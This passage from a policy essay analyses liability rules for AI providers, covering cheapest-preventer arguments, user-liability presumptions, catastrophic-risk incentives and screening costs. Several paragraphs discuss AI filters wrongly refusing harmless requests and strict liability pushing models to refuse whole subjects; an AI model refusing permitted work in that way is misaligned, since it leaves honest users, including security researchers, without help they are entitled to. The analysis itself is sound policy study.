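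This is convincing for users who want to obey the law. It is much less convincing for a fraudster, who could avoid the harm without spending anything by not committing fraud, but whom the police may never find. It is more useful to compare only people whom the law can reach and who have money to pay damages.

Among those people, the cheapest preventer can change with the share of harmful use. Suppose a bank can stop fraudulent transfers at an average cost of $20 each by phoning customers before they make unusual payments. That is cheaper than screening at B, at $100 for each harmful use stopped, but far more expensive than screening at C, at $0.05. Shavell adds that the idea of a cheapest preventer assumes one party can prevent the accident alone. If B's filter stops half of the fraudulent letters and the bank catches half of the resulting payments, it may be worth having both.

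### The case for holding users responsible

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, proposes in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* that courts presume the user is liable for what a model produces in response to a prompt. A victim could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for example because it intentionally designed a product for wrongdoing. The firm also proposes giving the authorities more money and expertise to pursue people who use AI to break the law.

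This rule gives much the same result as the share rule for the four providers. A could be liable, while B, C and D would normally not be. Its advantage is that A could not escape liability by adding a photo filter, because the exception depends on design and intent. Protecting D is one of the rule's purposes, because developers who had to pay for strangers' misuse would have less reason to release open models.

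The White House has taken a similar position. According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), its framework of 20 March 2026 advised against letting states hold developers responsible when other people break the law with their models. Yet Stanciuc reports that in September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The two statements are compatible only if a phishing letter counts as generated by the user rather than the developer.

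The firm's best argument is that developers would design their models too cautiously. The firm accepts that developers are better placed than users to change a model, but expects many of the changes to be too broad. A company that wanted to bring the risk close to zero might make its model refuse whole subjects or limit users to fixed prompts.

But fifty criminals could be sending C 20,000 harmful requests a month, and C could halve that number for $500. If the presumption leaves only the criminals liable, C has no legal reason to spend the money, and victims may find nobody to sue. The firm also proposes that each defendant pay only its own share of the fault, which would make this worse. If a jury blames a thief who has vanished for 90% of a $10,000 loss and C for 10%, the victim gets $1,000. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, which some states still apply, C could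 have to pay the full $10,000 and try to recover the rest from the thief.

### When one request causes the disaster

Neither the share nor the volume gives any warning of a single catastrophic misuse. If somebody uses B next month to help design a virus or shut down a power grid, both numbers for that kind of harm will be zero until then. Even 10 billion requests without a disaster would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above about three in 10 billion. If a disaster costs $1 billion, that rate would mean an expected loss of 30 cents a request, compared with one cent a request for B's everyday misuse if the average loss is $1,000.

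Making the developer pay afterwards does not solve the problem if it cannot afford to. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can choose between three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
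|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme would be best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one because it can never lose more than its $5 billion. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, which imposes strict liability above a severity threshold, has this weakness unless the developer also carries enough insurance.

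Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. His figures fully support this only for the advanced programme. If adopting it is enough for a court to excuse the developer, the developer pays $50 million and avoids liability, which is cheaper than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. But if the court would excuse only the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million. A company that cared only about money would then choose the basic programme and risk liability, so the stricter standard would produce a worse result than the more lenient one.

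No rule that only takes away the developer's assets can fix this. Doing nothing would cost the developer an expected $100 million, half the price of the comprehensive programme. The state would have to require the programme in advance and check that the company was running it, regardless of how many past misuses were counted. Ramakrishnan also concludes that liability is not enough for frontier AI and that advance regulation is urgently needed.

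### Small companies and honest users

Screening has fixed costs as well as a cost per request. If a provider must spend $2 million a year on staff, software and audits, that adds almost nothing to B's cost per request. A new general assistant with a million requests a month and B's share of harmful use would have only ten harmful uses a month. If screening stopped half of them, the company would pay about $33,000 for each one it prevented. a16z warns that heavy legal risks could create a "liability cartel" of large companies that can afford them. The firm invests in start-ups, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the arithmetic supports it in this case.

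Small size alone is not a good reason to exempt a provider, though. C also has a million requests a month. With the same fixed costs, it would spend about $17 for each harmful use it stopped, which is still worthwhile if the average loss is $1,000. The new assistant deserves an exemption because it has only ten harmful uses a month. The payment rule would be less of a burden on it than a compulsory programme, since ten losses of $1,000 come to at most $10,000 a month. One unusually expensive fraud could still ruin it if it were uninsured.

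Screening also burdens honest users. If the filter wrongly refuses one harmless request in 1,000, B refuses about 10 million harmless requests a month while stopping 50,000 harmful ones, or 200 wrongful refusals for each harmful request stopped. C wrongly refuses 980 requests and stops 10,000. If each wrongful refusal costs a user a dollar's worth of time, the full cost of preventing one harmful use at B rises from $100 to $300. If it costs the user $5, the full cost is $1,100, and the filter does more harm than good.

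Providers will tend to ignore these costs if the law charges them only for misuse. That is why Ramakrishnan expects strict liability to make models withhold useful answers. A provider could also turn away entire groups, such as independent security researchers, much as banks have closed the accounts of money-transfer shops. A controls rule can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to test how often a provider refuses lawful requests, as well as how often it misses harmful ones.

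### Repairing the combined rule

With a 50,000 trigger, the combined rule gives C no duties, although C can stop a harmful use for five cents. The trigger can be much lower, and should be, perhaps 1,000 harmful uses a month, because crossing it does not make anyone liable. Banks must report suspicious transactions of as little as $5,000 for a similar reason. At 1,000, the rule would cover A, B and C but not the new assistant with ten harmful uses. B's count would be so far above the trigger that ordinary measurement error would not matter.

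A provider could still stay under 1,000 by not looking for harmful use. The law would therefore need to require every provider above a certain amount of total traffic to label a random sample of requests. This would take little work for a company like C, since a few thousand requests would be enough.

The share test also needs some flexibility. Strangers used one company's photo tool for clothes shops to undress people in photos, and it would be harsh to conclude in the first month that the company had built the tool for harm. A share of harmful use above 10% could instead create a presumption that it did, which the company could rebut by showing that it had a lawful purpose and acted quickly once it knew of the misuse.

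The last part of the rule, liability for failed controls, raises a problem of proof. A victim normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the provider had done its duty, and "probably" means a chance of more than 50%. If adequate screening would have stopped half of the harmful uses at B, no victim could prove that it would have stopped theirs, so B could run no filter and win every case. If adequate screening would have stopped 51%, B might lose every case. A legislature could avoid this by making B pay a percentage of each proven loss, equal to the percentage of harmful uses that screening would have stopped. At 50%, a victim who lost $10,000 would get $5,000.

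The rule would also have to state how bad a failure must be before the provider is liable. FinCEN's proposed test for banks, a "significant or systemic" failure, would protect B if one fraudster got past a good filter, but not if B had switched the filter off to save money.

A's owner would find this version harder to avoid. Adding the photo filter would bring the share of harmful use below 10%, but the app would still have 80,000 harmful uses, so it would have duties that an undressing feature without consent checks could not meet. Splitting the company would not help if the law counted companies under common control as one.

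The rule is still weakest for D. The law could require D to test its model before release, check how easily other people can remove the safeguards, and release the most dangerous abilities in stages. The law could also treat any company that hosts D's model for customers as a provider with its own count. The rule would still not cover people who run the model on their own computers, and D could not recall their copies even if a court later held that it should never have released the model.
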